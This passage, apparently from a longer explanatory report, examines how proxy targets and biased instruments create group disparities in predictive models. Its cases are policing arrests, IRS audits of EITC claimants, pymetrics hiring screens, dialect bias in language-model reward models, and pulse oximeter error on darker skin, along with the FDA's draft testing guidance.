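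None of the models in the admissions experiment received gender, so it provides a cleaner comparison. When Isley and colleagues combined the rubric with the embeddings, the model predicted the biased scores more accurately than a model using only the rubric, but the true scores less accurately. A developer who compared the two models on the recorded, biased scores would therefore choose the worse one. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* reports a similar problem in a synthetic health insurance dataset, where tests against a biased proxy hid unfairness in predictions of the true outcome.

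### Other ways a target can go wrong

The calculation so far assumes that everyone has a recorded target and that the only fault is measurement error. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome measurement error. They also describe four other faults, all of which arise when the decision a model informs can also affect the outcome.

| Fault | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from the true outcome | Spending stands in for illness |
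| Intervention effects | An earlier decision changed the outcome | Extra care kept some patients well, so similar patients now look low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision | A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions treated some kinds of people differently, so the recorded outcomes over- or underrepresent them | Courts released few defendants from one group, so little is known about how released members of that group behave |
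| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A social worker acted on a phone call that the model's data leave out |

Intervention effects can make a model underestimate risk for the people who would benefit most from help. Selection bias makes the problem of selective labels worse because the missing outcomes then belong disproportionately to certain groups. Confounding is especially hard to correct because standard causal methods cannot fully adjust for unrecorded factors.

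Some tasks avoid these four faults. A model that estimates the nutrients in a meal does not change the meal, so the only possible fault is measurement error. A hospital's care programme can change both illness and spending, so all five faults are possible.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for child welfare tools. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy target perfectly and ask what would still worry them about using it. Better prediction cannot resolve those worries, which often concern the choice of target.

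## In which other fields have proxy targets produced group gaps?

Policing, tax enforcement, hiring and the training of language models all rely on proxy targets, and researchers have found group gaps in each. The evidence is strongest for tax enforcement because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some people at random and so has a measure of the true outcome, which the other three fields rarely have.

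| Field | True outcome | Proxy target | Why the two can differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Offences | Arrests | Police watch some places more closely and solve some crimes more often |
| Tax | Total unpaid tax | Errors in refundable credits | Groups tend to make different kinds of errors |
| Hiring | Ability to do the job | Being a current employee, or a manager's rating | Earlier decisions favoured some groups |
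| Language models | A good answer | The answer that a rater prefers | Raters may judge some dialects or opinions more harshly |

### Policing: arrests in place of offences

Some police departments use models to forecast where crime will happen, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Both kinds of model commonly learn from arrests, which depend on what people did and on whether the police caught them.

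Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and a patrol team makes ten arrests a year wherever it works. A department with six teams in North and four in South would record 60 arrests in North and 40 in South. A model trained on those arrests would predict 50% more crime in North. If the department then divided its teams in proportion to the forecast, it would again send six to North and four to South, and the next year's arrests would match the forecast. If it instead moved one team a year to the neighbourhood with the higher forecast, North would have 80 arrests and South 20 after two years. Each year's data would seem to confirm the model, even though both neighbourhoods still had the same amount of crime.

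Scores for individuals would have the same error. At the start, 6% of offences in North lead to an arrest, compared with 4% in South. Someone from North is therefore about one and a half times as likely to have a new arrest as someone from South who offends equally often. If a larger share of residents are Black in North than in South, this also produces a gap between racial groups.

The example assumes that police discover crimes by patrolling. That is realistic for drug possession but less so for robbery, which victims can report. A defender of arrest data can therefore argue that arrests for violent crime are a fairer record.

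*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) tests this argument by comparing arrests with all recorded violent crimes, including those with no arrest. For assault and robbery, police generally arrested a larger share of White offenders than of Black offenders. A model trained on those arrests would understate the risk from Black offenders relative to White ones, the opposite of the patrol example. One explanation that fits the results is that police put fewer resources into solving the least serious violent crimes when the victims are Black.

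Arrest rates also varied widely by place and type of offence. When the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of each crime, the size and direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included, so no single figure describes the bias. They warn that risk tools could severely underestimate reoffending in some groups, such as sex offenders.

Recorded crimes are not a fully independent measure of offending. They leave out unreported crimes, and if the police never caught the offender, their recorded race has to come from a victim or witness. The study covers only violent crime, so it cannot show whether drug arrests are more distorted. But it shows that arrests for violent crime are not a neutral record, even if patrols affect them less.

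### Tax: credit errors in place of unpaid tax

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). They estimate that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it neither records race nor uses it to select returns.

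Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. Claimants with children can receive more, but each child must be related to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year.

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. In the researchers' main calculation, this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates. About 70% of the gap arises because the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants but 1.04% of other claimants. Other ways of dividing up the gap put the share due to this difference among claimants between 32% and 83%.

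#### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black (b) from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They started with the Black share of the population and adjusted it for how common each name and neighbourhood is among Black people and among everyone else. They treated the three characteristics as independent within each group, which is probably wrong but has worked well enough in other studies.

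They then calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first counts each taxpayer partly as Black, with weight b, and partly as not Black, with weight 1 − b. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second fits a straight line showing how the audit rate rises with b and divides its height at b = 1 by its height at b = 0, which gives the ratio of 4.7.

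The first figure is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same b, because the weights assign some of the Black taxpayers' audits to the other group. The second is too high if the IRS audits people with a higher b more often than others of the same race, perhaps because people with a higher b tend to be poorer. To check, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Both conditions held, so the true ratio should lie between the two figures. Voter records from six other states gave similar results.

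Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, compared the same method with data on people's race and found that it overstates the probability that non-White people are White, so it understated EITC differences between White and non-White taxpayers. Their abstract covers the credit, not audits, but an error in this direction is no reason to think the method created the audit gap.

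#### What happened when the target changed

To explain the gap, the researchers needed to know how much tax people really owed. Ordinary audits cannot show this because they cover only the returns the IRS chose, a problem called selective labels. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns for research, checking them almost line by line. The researchers pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits and used the EITC claimants among them to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. Each simulation below audits 1.45% of claimants, close to the real rate.

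| How returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted errors in refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true errors in refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from credit errors to total unpaid tax reversed the gap. The IRS keeps the details of its selection process secret, but according to public documents, its main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for people who do not qualify for refundable credits. The model that predicted credit errors also produced nearly the same audit rates as the IRS. The choice of target is therefore a convincing explanation for much of the gap.

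The two targets identify different mistakes. Credit errors often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The researchers estimate that 26.6% of Black claimants' returns contained such an error, compared with 16.3% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that Black Americans have a lower marriage rate, and people who live with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child.

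The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who understate their business income so much that they appear to qualify for the credit. A credit error cannot exceed the value of the credit, but the tax due on unreported income has no such limit. Among Black claimants, 1.0% were in the top tenth of those who understated business income, compared with about 2.0% of other claimants.

The target explains only part of the gap. Selecting the largest true credit errors would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was almost 2 points. Missing data may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child is related to the claimant, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father.

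*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes a similar weakness in how the IRS measures success. The IRS tries to keep down the share of audits that yield no extra revenue. If a taxpayer does not answer its letters, it usually disallows the claim and counts the audit as a success. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to answer. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it may keep selecting people who tend not to reply rather than people who broke the rules.

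#### The case for auditing credit errors

The IRS had reason to focus on credits, because Congress and government watchdogs pressed it to reduce wrongful EITC payments and these audits are cheap. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS selected the same number of claimants by total unpaid tax, the share with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of auditing EITC returns would rise almost tenfold.

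Elzayn and colleagues reply that the extra tax would far exceed the extra cost. In their simulations, returns chosen by predicted total unpaid tax averaged $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those chosen by predicted credit errors. They concede that the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants until it had more trained staff. Their results undermine the financial case for the old target, but an agency could still decide that protecting credit programmes matters more than collecting the most tax.

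The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers who target Black and low-income communities. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) could not verify this explanation. The IRS estimated that Black taxpayers made up 20% of all EITC claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers. Even if the IRS had audited only clients of high-risk preparers, all at the same rate, Black claimants would have faced about 1.4 times the audit rate of other claimants, but the actual ratio was at least 2.9.

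#### The agency's response

In a September 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) said its internal work had validated the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits focused on refundable credits and said it had changed how its scoring used information about where children live.

The main division responsible for these audits started 53% fewer EITC audits in the 2024 fiscal year (86,521) than in 2023 (183,607), according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two others, one of which looks for errors in business expenses.

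With fewer audits, fewer Black claimants are audited, but the ratio between the groups could stay the same. By May 2025, the IRS had no results showing whether its new methods had narrowed the gap. TIGTA criticised it for not setting measurable goals, and the IRS agreed to define some.

### Hiring: current employees in place of able ones

Employers never find out how well rejected applicants would have done, so hiring models often learn from records of whom employers hired or how managers rated those employees. Either kind of record can pass earlier favouritism on to the model.

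*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose models use current employees as the target. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The score therefore measures how closely an applicant's play resembles current employees' play, not how well the applicant would do the job.

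The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Among applicants who stated their race, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. US regulators compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and may investigate if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The ratio for Black and White applicants was 0.90, so the models appeared to pass.

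However, the US guidelines apply to each job separately. When the researchers tested individual positions, 10.6% of the 772 with enough data failed for Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received 14.7% of the group's applications. If the screen had recommended these groups for the failing positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

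Testing hundreds of positions will produce some failures by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants. After the correction, only 0.5% failed for White applicants. The failures occurred even though the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tries to remove group gaps from each model before using it.

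The data show who passed the screen but not who could do the job, so the study cannot rule out that the models chose the better applicants. It also cannot rule out that the gap comes from the games rather than from the choice of current employees as the target. But the target does not support the claim that the models chose better applicants, because it records only who held a job, not how well they did it. An employer would need separate evidence that high scorers perform better, and that this holds within each group.

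Race was also missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to undercount the affected applications and positions.

When many employers use the same vendor, the effects of a poor target can spread. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than expected if the decisions were independent. Some companies shared the same model, so an applicant it rejected at one company would also be rejected at the other.

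Overall averages also hid differences at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses another company's software to search for and shortlist candidates. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies there. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but a check of seven stages of the process revealed substantial disparities. The agency lacked key information about how the software matched candidates to jobs, so it can't easily judge whether the software predicts the right thing.

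Newer hiring tools use language models, which learn from far more than one employer's records but can still treat groups differently. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which changing only the name in a prompt shifted a language model's hiring decision. Such a paired test does not reveal the cause, but one possibility is the human ratings that developers use to train language models.

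### Language models: raters' choices in place of good answers

Developers commonly train chatbots to give answers that people prefer. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

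P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.41 gives about 60%. If raters choose the standard English version of equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will give that version a lead of about 0.41. The chatbot will then learn to avoid the other dialect, even though its answers were just as good.

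*Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, in reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters. Little public information exists about the people who rated text for popular training datasets, but the researchers consider it reasonable to assume that these raters do not represent everyone who uses or is affected by language models. The researchers also traced the public datasets used to train the reward models and estimated, with a dialect classifier, how much of the text resembled African American Language. This helps show whether the dialect is underrepresented, which could cause errors even if the raters were fair.

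*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports a paired test of whether reward models prefer Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (largely the same variety as the dialect discussed above). Most of the models favoured one or the other, but the direction changed with the task and the underlying language model. In one family of reward models, the average gap was 0.41 in favour of standard English when the developers started from a basic version of the Llama 8B model, and 0.19 in favour of the dialect when they started from a version further trained to follow instructions. If the scores follow the formula above, these gaps mean choosing standard English about 60% of the time in the first case and the dialect about 55% of the time in the second.

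The researchers also scored individual words and word fragments. Those that appeared only in dialect texts scored 0.55 points higher on average than those that appeared only in standard English. Low scores for dialect vocabulary therefore cannot explain why some models gave whole dialect passages lower scores.

These reversals are hard to explain if reward models simply copy raters' prejudice against a dialect, because a uniform prejudice should push the scores in the same direction on every task. The text's subject and the underlying language model also seem to matter, and the paired test cannot separate their effects from those of the raters' choices.

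Inconsistent preferences can still cause harm. Developers hope that this stage of training will correct a language model's earlier biases, but *The Dialect Tax* concludes that these reward models do not do so consistently. An average over all tasks could also be close to zero even if dialect speakers did worse on some of them. To measure how much the raters contribute, researchers could ask speakers and non-speakers of the dialect to judge the same answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

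## What happens when the measuring instrument reads groups differently?

If an instrument reads too high for one group, a model trained on its readings will learn to do the same, and a test against those readings will not reveal the error. The pulse oximeter, a finger device that estimates blood oxygen, is a well-studied example. It overestimates oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients, so dangerously low levels are more likely to look normal in Black patients. Spending, arrests and ratings depend on people's decisions, but an oximeter's errors can differ between groups even when everyone uses it the same way.

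### How light becomes an oxygen reading

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in blood, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of it that has oxygen bound. Haemoglobin absorbs more infrared light when it is carrying oxygen and more red light when it isn't. An oximeter shines red and infrared light into the skin, typically at 660 and 940 nanometres, and measures how much passes through or reflects back.

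Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the tissue, so both signals have a part that pulses (AC) and a steady part (DC). Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, set out the calculation that follows. The device divides the pulsing part by the steady part for each colour, then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

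R rises as oxygen saturation falls. The device converts R into a saturation reading using a calibration curve, which manufacturers derive from experiments on volunteers. The curve is a predictive model with one input, and the volunteers are its training population.

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared. If it removed a fixed share of the red light, AC_red and DC_red would fall by the same proportion and R would not change. But the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so it can change the mix of light that reaches the blood. Pigmented skin probably also scatters more red light. Putcha and colleagues argue that such effects make the red signal less responsive to changes in oxygen.

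Suppose a manufacturer calibrates a device mostly on light-skinned volunteers and obtains the curve

saturation = 110 − 25R

At a true saturation of 85%, these volunteers have an R of 1. If darker skin lowers R to 0.88 at the same saturation, the device displays 88%. Every device with this curve repeats the error, and taking more readings does not help. Recalibrating on equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned volunteers would only split the error between the two groups, because one curve cannot fit both. The device would need a second input, such as a measurement of pigment, or a design that pigment affects less.

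### Isolating the effect of pigment

Patients with different skin tones can differ in illness, circulation and treatment, so a hospital study cannot easily isolate the effect of pigment. Putcha and colleagues used Hampshire pigs, which have dark and pale patches of skin. They placed matching sensors on neighbouring patches, or in one case on a dark ear and a pale ear, so that each pair measured the same animal at the same time. They then lowered the oxygen in the pigs' air until saturation fell from about 100% to 70%, and took around ten arterial blood samples during each run to measure the true saturation.

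For the same fall in oxygen, R changed less on dark skin than on pale skin. The difference came from the red signal, since skin color left the infrared signal largely unaffected. An oximeter that used one curve for everyone would therefore overestimate oxygen in dark skin, and the error would grow as the true level fell. Putcha and colleagues cite a laboratory study and a review of 44 studies that found the same pattern in people.

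The experiment is good evidence that pigment can cause the error, but it does not show how large the error is in patients. It used only two pigs and produced six usable pairs of recordings. The sensors measured reflected light, whereas many finger clips measure light that passes through the finger. The researchers also kept the lamps equally bright on both kinds of skin, which may have weakened the signal from dark patches. They could not rule out that differences in blood vessels contributed.

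### How often does a normal reading hide low oxygen?

Doctors can check an oximeter's reading by measuring oxygen saturation directly in blood drawn from an artery. When the blood sample shows low oxygen but the oximeter does not, researchers call it hidden or occult hypoxaemia. The table compares three large American studies that all define low oxygen as an arterial saturation below 88%. The first, by Sjoding and colleagues (2020), drew wide attention to the problem. The others are *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) and *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022).

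| Study | Patients | Oximeter reading | Hidden hypoxaemia, Black patients | Hidden hypoxaemia, White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues | Intensive care or receiving oxygen | 92–96% | 11.4% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| Wong and colleagues | Mostly intensive care | 88% or more | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.4 |
| Valbuena and colleagues | General wards of veterans' hospitals | 92% or more | 19.6% | 15.6% | 1.3 |

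The rates are not directly comparable because the studies included different patients and readings. All three found more hidden hypoxaemia in Black patients, but the gaps in the later two were much smaller than in the first. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024) combined 15 studies covering 207,464 hospital patients. They estimate that hidden hypoxaemia is 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in White patients (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 1.90). They have only moderate confidence in this conclusion, partly because the studies relied on old medical records that often did not identify the device. None of the studies covered outpatients.

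Hospitals also draw arterial blood from only some patients, a problem called selective labels. In the data that Wong and colleagues used, 5.6% of White patients' hospital visits included an arterial blood test, compared with 3.4% for Asian, 2.8% for Black and 1.9% for Hispanic patients. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were more worried about them, the tested Black patients would be sicker, and the comparison would overstate how much of the gap the oximeter causes. But illness does not seem to explain the whole gap, because Valbuena and colleagues still found a rate 4 percentage points higher in Black patients after adjusting for age, sex, diagnoses and other illnesses.

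Selective testing makes it harder to estimate how many cases were missed in total. Valbuena and colleagues calculate that Black patients on these wards had about 573,000 more instances of hidden hypoxaemia from 2013 to 2019 than they would have had if oximeters had worked as well for them as for White patients. Their estimate assumes that readings without a blood test were wrong as often as similar readings with one. Doctors are more likely to order a test when they suspect a problem, so the true number may well be lower.

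Missed low oxygen, or hidden hypoxaemia, is associated with worse outcomes. Among Black patients in the study by Wong and colleagues, about 21% of those with hidden hypoxaemia died in hospital, compared with 15% of those without it. White patients showed a similar pattern. The association remained after adjustment for age, sex and organ failure, but it does not prove that the wrong readings caused the deaths, since hidden hypoxaemia was also more common in patients whose lungs were failing.

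### Small averages and uncertain skin tones

Some differences between groups were small or absent. Wong and colleagues found that at most oximeter readings, average true saturation differed only slightly between racial groups. Asian patients had almost the same rate of hidden hypoxaemia as White patients (4.8% against 4.9%). In the veterans' hospitals, the unadjusted rate for Hispanic patients was 16.2%, and the difference from the White rate could easily be due to chance.

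A small average difference can accompany a larger gap in missed cases because doctors act on thresholds and individual errors vary widely. At a given reading, true saturation varied more among Black patients. The risk of hidden hypoxaemia reached 5% at a reading of 94% for White patients, but at a reading of 97% for Black and Hispanic patients. A doctor who treated 95% as equally reassuring for everyone would accept a higher risk for Black and Hispanic patients.

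Doctors cannot reliably use a single blood test to correct later oximeter readings. Valbuena and colleagues looked at patients whose first oximeter reading closely matched their blood test. If such a patient later had a reading of 92%, the estimated chance of hidden hypoxaemia was 2.7% for White patients and 12.9% for Black patients. The estimate for Black patients is very imprecise, with an interval that extends to 29%.

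All 15 studies in the meta-analysis grouped patients by recorded race rather than skin tone, so they may understate the error in the darkest-skinned patients. Race can also be a proxy for causes other than pigment. In 2022, outside experts convened by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that poor blood flow and other factors explain part of the gap. A study would have to measure skin tone and blood flow in the same patients to separate these causes.

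### From a wrong reading to a wrong label

Suppose an oximeter is accurate for Group A but reads 3 points too high for Group B, and a developer defines "low oxygen" as a reading below 90%. A person in Group B with a true saturation of 88% gets a reading of 91%, so the training data label that person healthy. If a model also predicts "healthy", a test that uses the same kind of labels counts its answer as correct.

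Suppose 100 people in Group B have a true saturation below 90%, and 40 of them are between 87% and 90%. The oximeter puts all 40 at 90% or above, so only 60 people receive the "low oxygen" label. A model that reproduces every label has a measured sensitivity of 100%, but its sensitivity to truly low oxygen is 60%. A subgroup test would not reveal the gap, because the model would also score 100% in Group A.

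The consequences differ if the oximeter reading is an input and the target is a blood test. Suppose a reading of 91% comes equally often from each group, but the true saturation is 91% for Group A and 88% for Group B. A model given only the reading would predict 89.5% for both groups. If it also received measured skin tone, it could learn to correct for the difference. If the oximeter reading were the target instead, skin tone would help the model reproduce the error more exactly.

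Developers often have no better label. Putcha and colleagues cite a 2018 study of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, in which only 1.1% had an arterial blood test. They also describe how oximeter readings replace blood tests in decisions about care:

- A common handbook for ranking emergency patients by urgency requires an oximeter reading for everyone with breathing problems.
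- Researchers validated two severity scores for blood clots in the lungs using arterial saturation, but common online calculators also accept oximeter readings.
- Medicare covers home oxygen for patients with a saturation below 88%, and accepts either kind of measurement. If an oximeter reads 3 points too high, a patient at 86% appears not to qualify.

Errors can also reach a model through treatment records. Parr and colleagues cite studies of COVID-19 patients that linked differences in oximeter accuracy to racial gaps in who received extra oxygen and drugs such as dexamethasone. A model trained to predict those treatments could learn the gaps even if its inputs included no oximeter readings.

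### Sleep apnoea: an error inside a severity score

In obstructive sleep apnoea, a person's airway repeatedly narrows or closes during sleep. Clinics measure the condition's severity partly by counting breathing disturbances, and one standard rule counts a disturbance only if blood oxygen falls by at least 4%. The severity score therefore depends partly on the oximeter's readings.

An error of the same size at every level would not affect this rule. If a device always read 3 points too high, a fall from 96% to 92% would appear as a fall from 99% to 95%, which is still 4 points. But the pig experiment suggests the error grows as oxygen falls, so a fall looks smaller than it is. If an oximeter registered only four-fifths of each fall, a true drop of 4 points would appear as 3.2 and would not count.

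Azarbarzin and colleagues examined this in two large American cohorts, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis and the Sleep Heart Health Study. They used airflow to identify breathing disturbances, then checked how many also met the oxygen rule. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that the proportion meeting the rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in the first cohort and 20% lower in the second. When the researchers scored severity by the heart's response to disturbances, they found no comparable racial gap.

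Such a difference could change a diagnosis, depending on the clinic's cut-off. Suppose two people each have 20 airflow disturbances an hour. If 75% of one person's disturbances meet the oxygen rule, that person scores 15 an hour. If the other person's proportion is 20% lower, at 60%, that person scores 12.

The heart-rate comparison makes it less likely that Black participants had milder disturbances. In both cohorts, the heart-rate score was associated with cardiovascular events or death among Black participants, while the oxygen-based scores showed no significant association. This suggests the oxygen scores missed something important to health. However, neither airflow nor heart rate measures true blood oxygen, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how far oxygen fell.

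The finding is more persuasive now than when the team presented an earlier analysis of 1,955 people from the first cohort. According to Healio (2023), the researchers were then unsure whether the difference should affect diagnosis or treatment. The newer work adds a second cohort and the link to later illness, but it does not show how many people were misdiagnosed. Azarbarzin wants more accurate measurements and does not propose separate diagnostic thresholds by race.

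A model trained on oxygen-based sleep scores would learn to undercount the same disturbances. Developers can check for this using airflow and heart-rate scores, which do not depend on the oximeter.

### The FDA's proposed test

The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, issued on 7 January 2025, recommends that manufacturers test new oximeters across skin tones. In the proposed study, at least 150 healthy adults undergo a controlled reduction in blood oxygen while researchers compare oximeter readings with arterial blood samples. The researchers should collect at least 3,000 pairs of measurements, covering saturations from 70% to 100%. They should also exclude anyone whose data helped create the device's calibration curve, just as developers keep test cases out of a model's training data.

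The draft uses two measures of skin tone. Researchers first match each person's forehead by eye to the ten-step Monk scale. At least a quarter of participants should fall into each of three groups: steps 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. An instrument then measures the skin's lightness (L*) and its position on a scale from blue to yellow (b*). The standard formula combines these into the individual typology angle (ITA):

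ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Lower angles mean darker skin. For example, at b* = 15, skin with L* = 65 has an angle of 45°, and skin with L* = 30 has an angle of about −53°. At least half of the people in the darkest Monk group should have a forehead angle of −50° or below, so that a manufacturer cannot fill the group with its lightest members. Researchers should also measure the angle where the sensor touches the skin.

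A device should meet three criteria:

| Test | Saturation of 70–85% | Saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | Below 3 points across the full range | Below 3 points across the full range |
| Largest gap in average error between Monk groups | Below 3.5 points | Below 1.5 points |
| Change in average error over 100° of ITA | Below 3.5 points | Below 1.5 points |

The overall error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each reading and its blood test. This figure alone can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a device is right on average for three-quarters of participants but reads 3 points too high for the rest, and errors within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. Its overall error is √(0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 13) = 2.5, which is below the limit, but the 3-point gap would fail the stricter test above 85%.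 Manufacturers should also show that the results meet each limit with statistical confidence, so a favourable average from a small or noisy sample is not enough.

These group tests improve substantially on overall accuracy alone, but they limit average error rather than the number of people whose low oxygen goes unnoticed. The hospital studies found that small average differences can accompany a larger gap in missed cases. The FDA's 2022 advisers also wanted a stricter limit on overall error, but the draft keeps 3 points, the top of the 2–3% range that Valbuena and colleagues give for existing approvals. It does call for the whole confidence interval to fall below that limit.

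The draft also relies on healthy volunteers, while many hospital patients have poor circulation. For that condition, it suggests testing accuracy with a machine that simulates a weak pulse, but elsewhere it says such machines are unsuitable for evaluating the accuracy of oxygen readings. The draft also says that agreement between raters using the Monk scale is high, but Cu and colleagues found much weaker agreement when people rated photographs of hospital patients. The instrument measurements partly make up for this weakness.

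Even a final version would not be legally binding, and it would mainly affect new devices. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA also recommended that manufacturers check oximeters already on the market and submit the results. The agency plans to publish a list of devices whose labels state that they perform similarly across skin tones, which would help hospitals choose replacements.

The FDA has been slow to finalize its guidance on oximeters. It first warned about their accuracy in 2021 and missed its target of publishing the draft in fiscal 2024. It accepted comments until 10 March 2025, but the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* left the guidance off both priority lists and listed it as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency moved it to the second-tier list for fiscal 2027.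 The FDA publishes documents on that list if resources permit, so the guidance entered the new fiscal year as a draft with no firm completion date.

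## Why do models fail on people unlike those they were trained on?

A model can fail on a group even when every label is correct, because training minimises the average error over all the training cases. A group with 5% of the cases has 5% of the weight in that average. Suppose a change to the model would lower Group B's average error by 10 points and raise Group A's by 1. If the groups were equally large, the overall average would fall by 4.5 points, so training would make the change. If Group B supplied only 5% of the cases, the overall average would rise by 0.45 points, so training would not make it.

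When the relation between input and outcome differs between two groups, a model with limited capacity has too few adjustable numbers to fit both patterns, so it mostly fits the majority's. A larger model can fit both if it has enough cases from the smaller group and inputs that show which pattern applies.

### When more data helps and when it doesn't

Groups can differ in how common certain inputs are, even if the same rule holds for everyone. Suppose the correct output is y = 2x up to x = 10, then rises by 4 for each additional unit of x. Group A's inputs are all below 10, and most of Group B's are above it. A model trained only on Group A learns y = 2x, so at x = 15 it predicts 30 when the correct answer is 40. Adding cases from Group B provides examples of the steeper slope, and a model that can change slope at x = 10 will then be right for everyone.

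The same input can also correspond to different outputs in different groups. Suppose instead that y = 2x for Group A and y = 4x for Group B, and that both groups have the same distribution of inputs. If the model fits a single line through zero by minimising the average squared error, its slope will be the average of 2 and 4, weighted by each group's share of the data.

| Training data | Slope | Prediction at x = 10 | Group A (correct answer 20) | Group B (correct answer 40) |
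|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% Group A, 5% Group B | 2.1 | 21 | 1 too high | 19 too low |
| Half from each group | 3 | 30 | 10 too high | 10 too low |
| Half from each group, with group as an input | 2 or 4 | 20 or 40 | Correct | Correct |

Balancing the data only redistributes the error between the groups, as it would for a pulse oximeter with a single calibration curve. If 95% of the people the model serves belong to Group A, balancing also raises the average squared error across everyone served from 19 to 100 at x = 10. An extra input that distinguishes the two cases lets the model learn both lines, even with the original 95:5 mix, provided that Group B has enough data to estimate its slope. This input doesn't have to be group membership.

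*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) gives a more general way to choose a remedy. It splits each group's average error into three parts:

average error = noise + bias + variance

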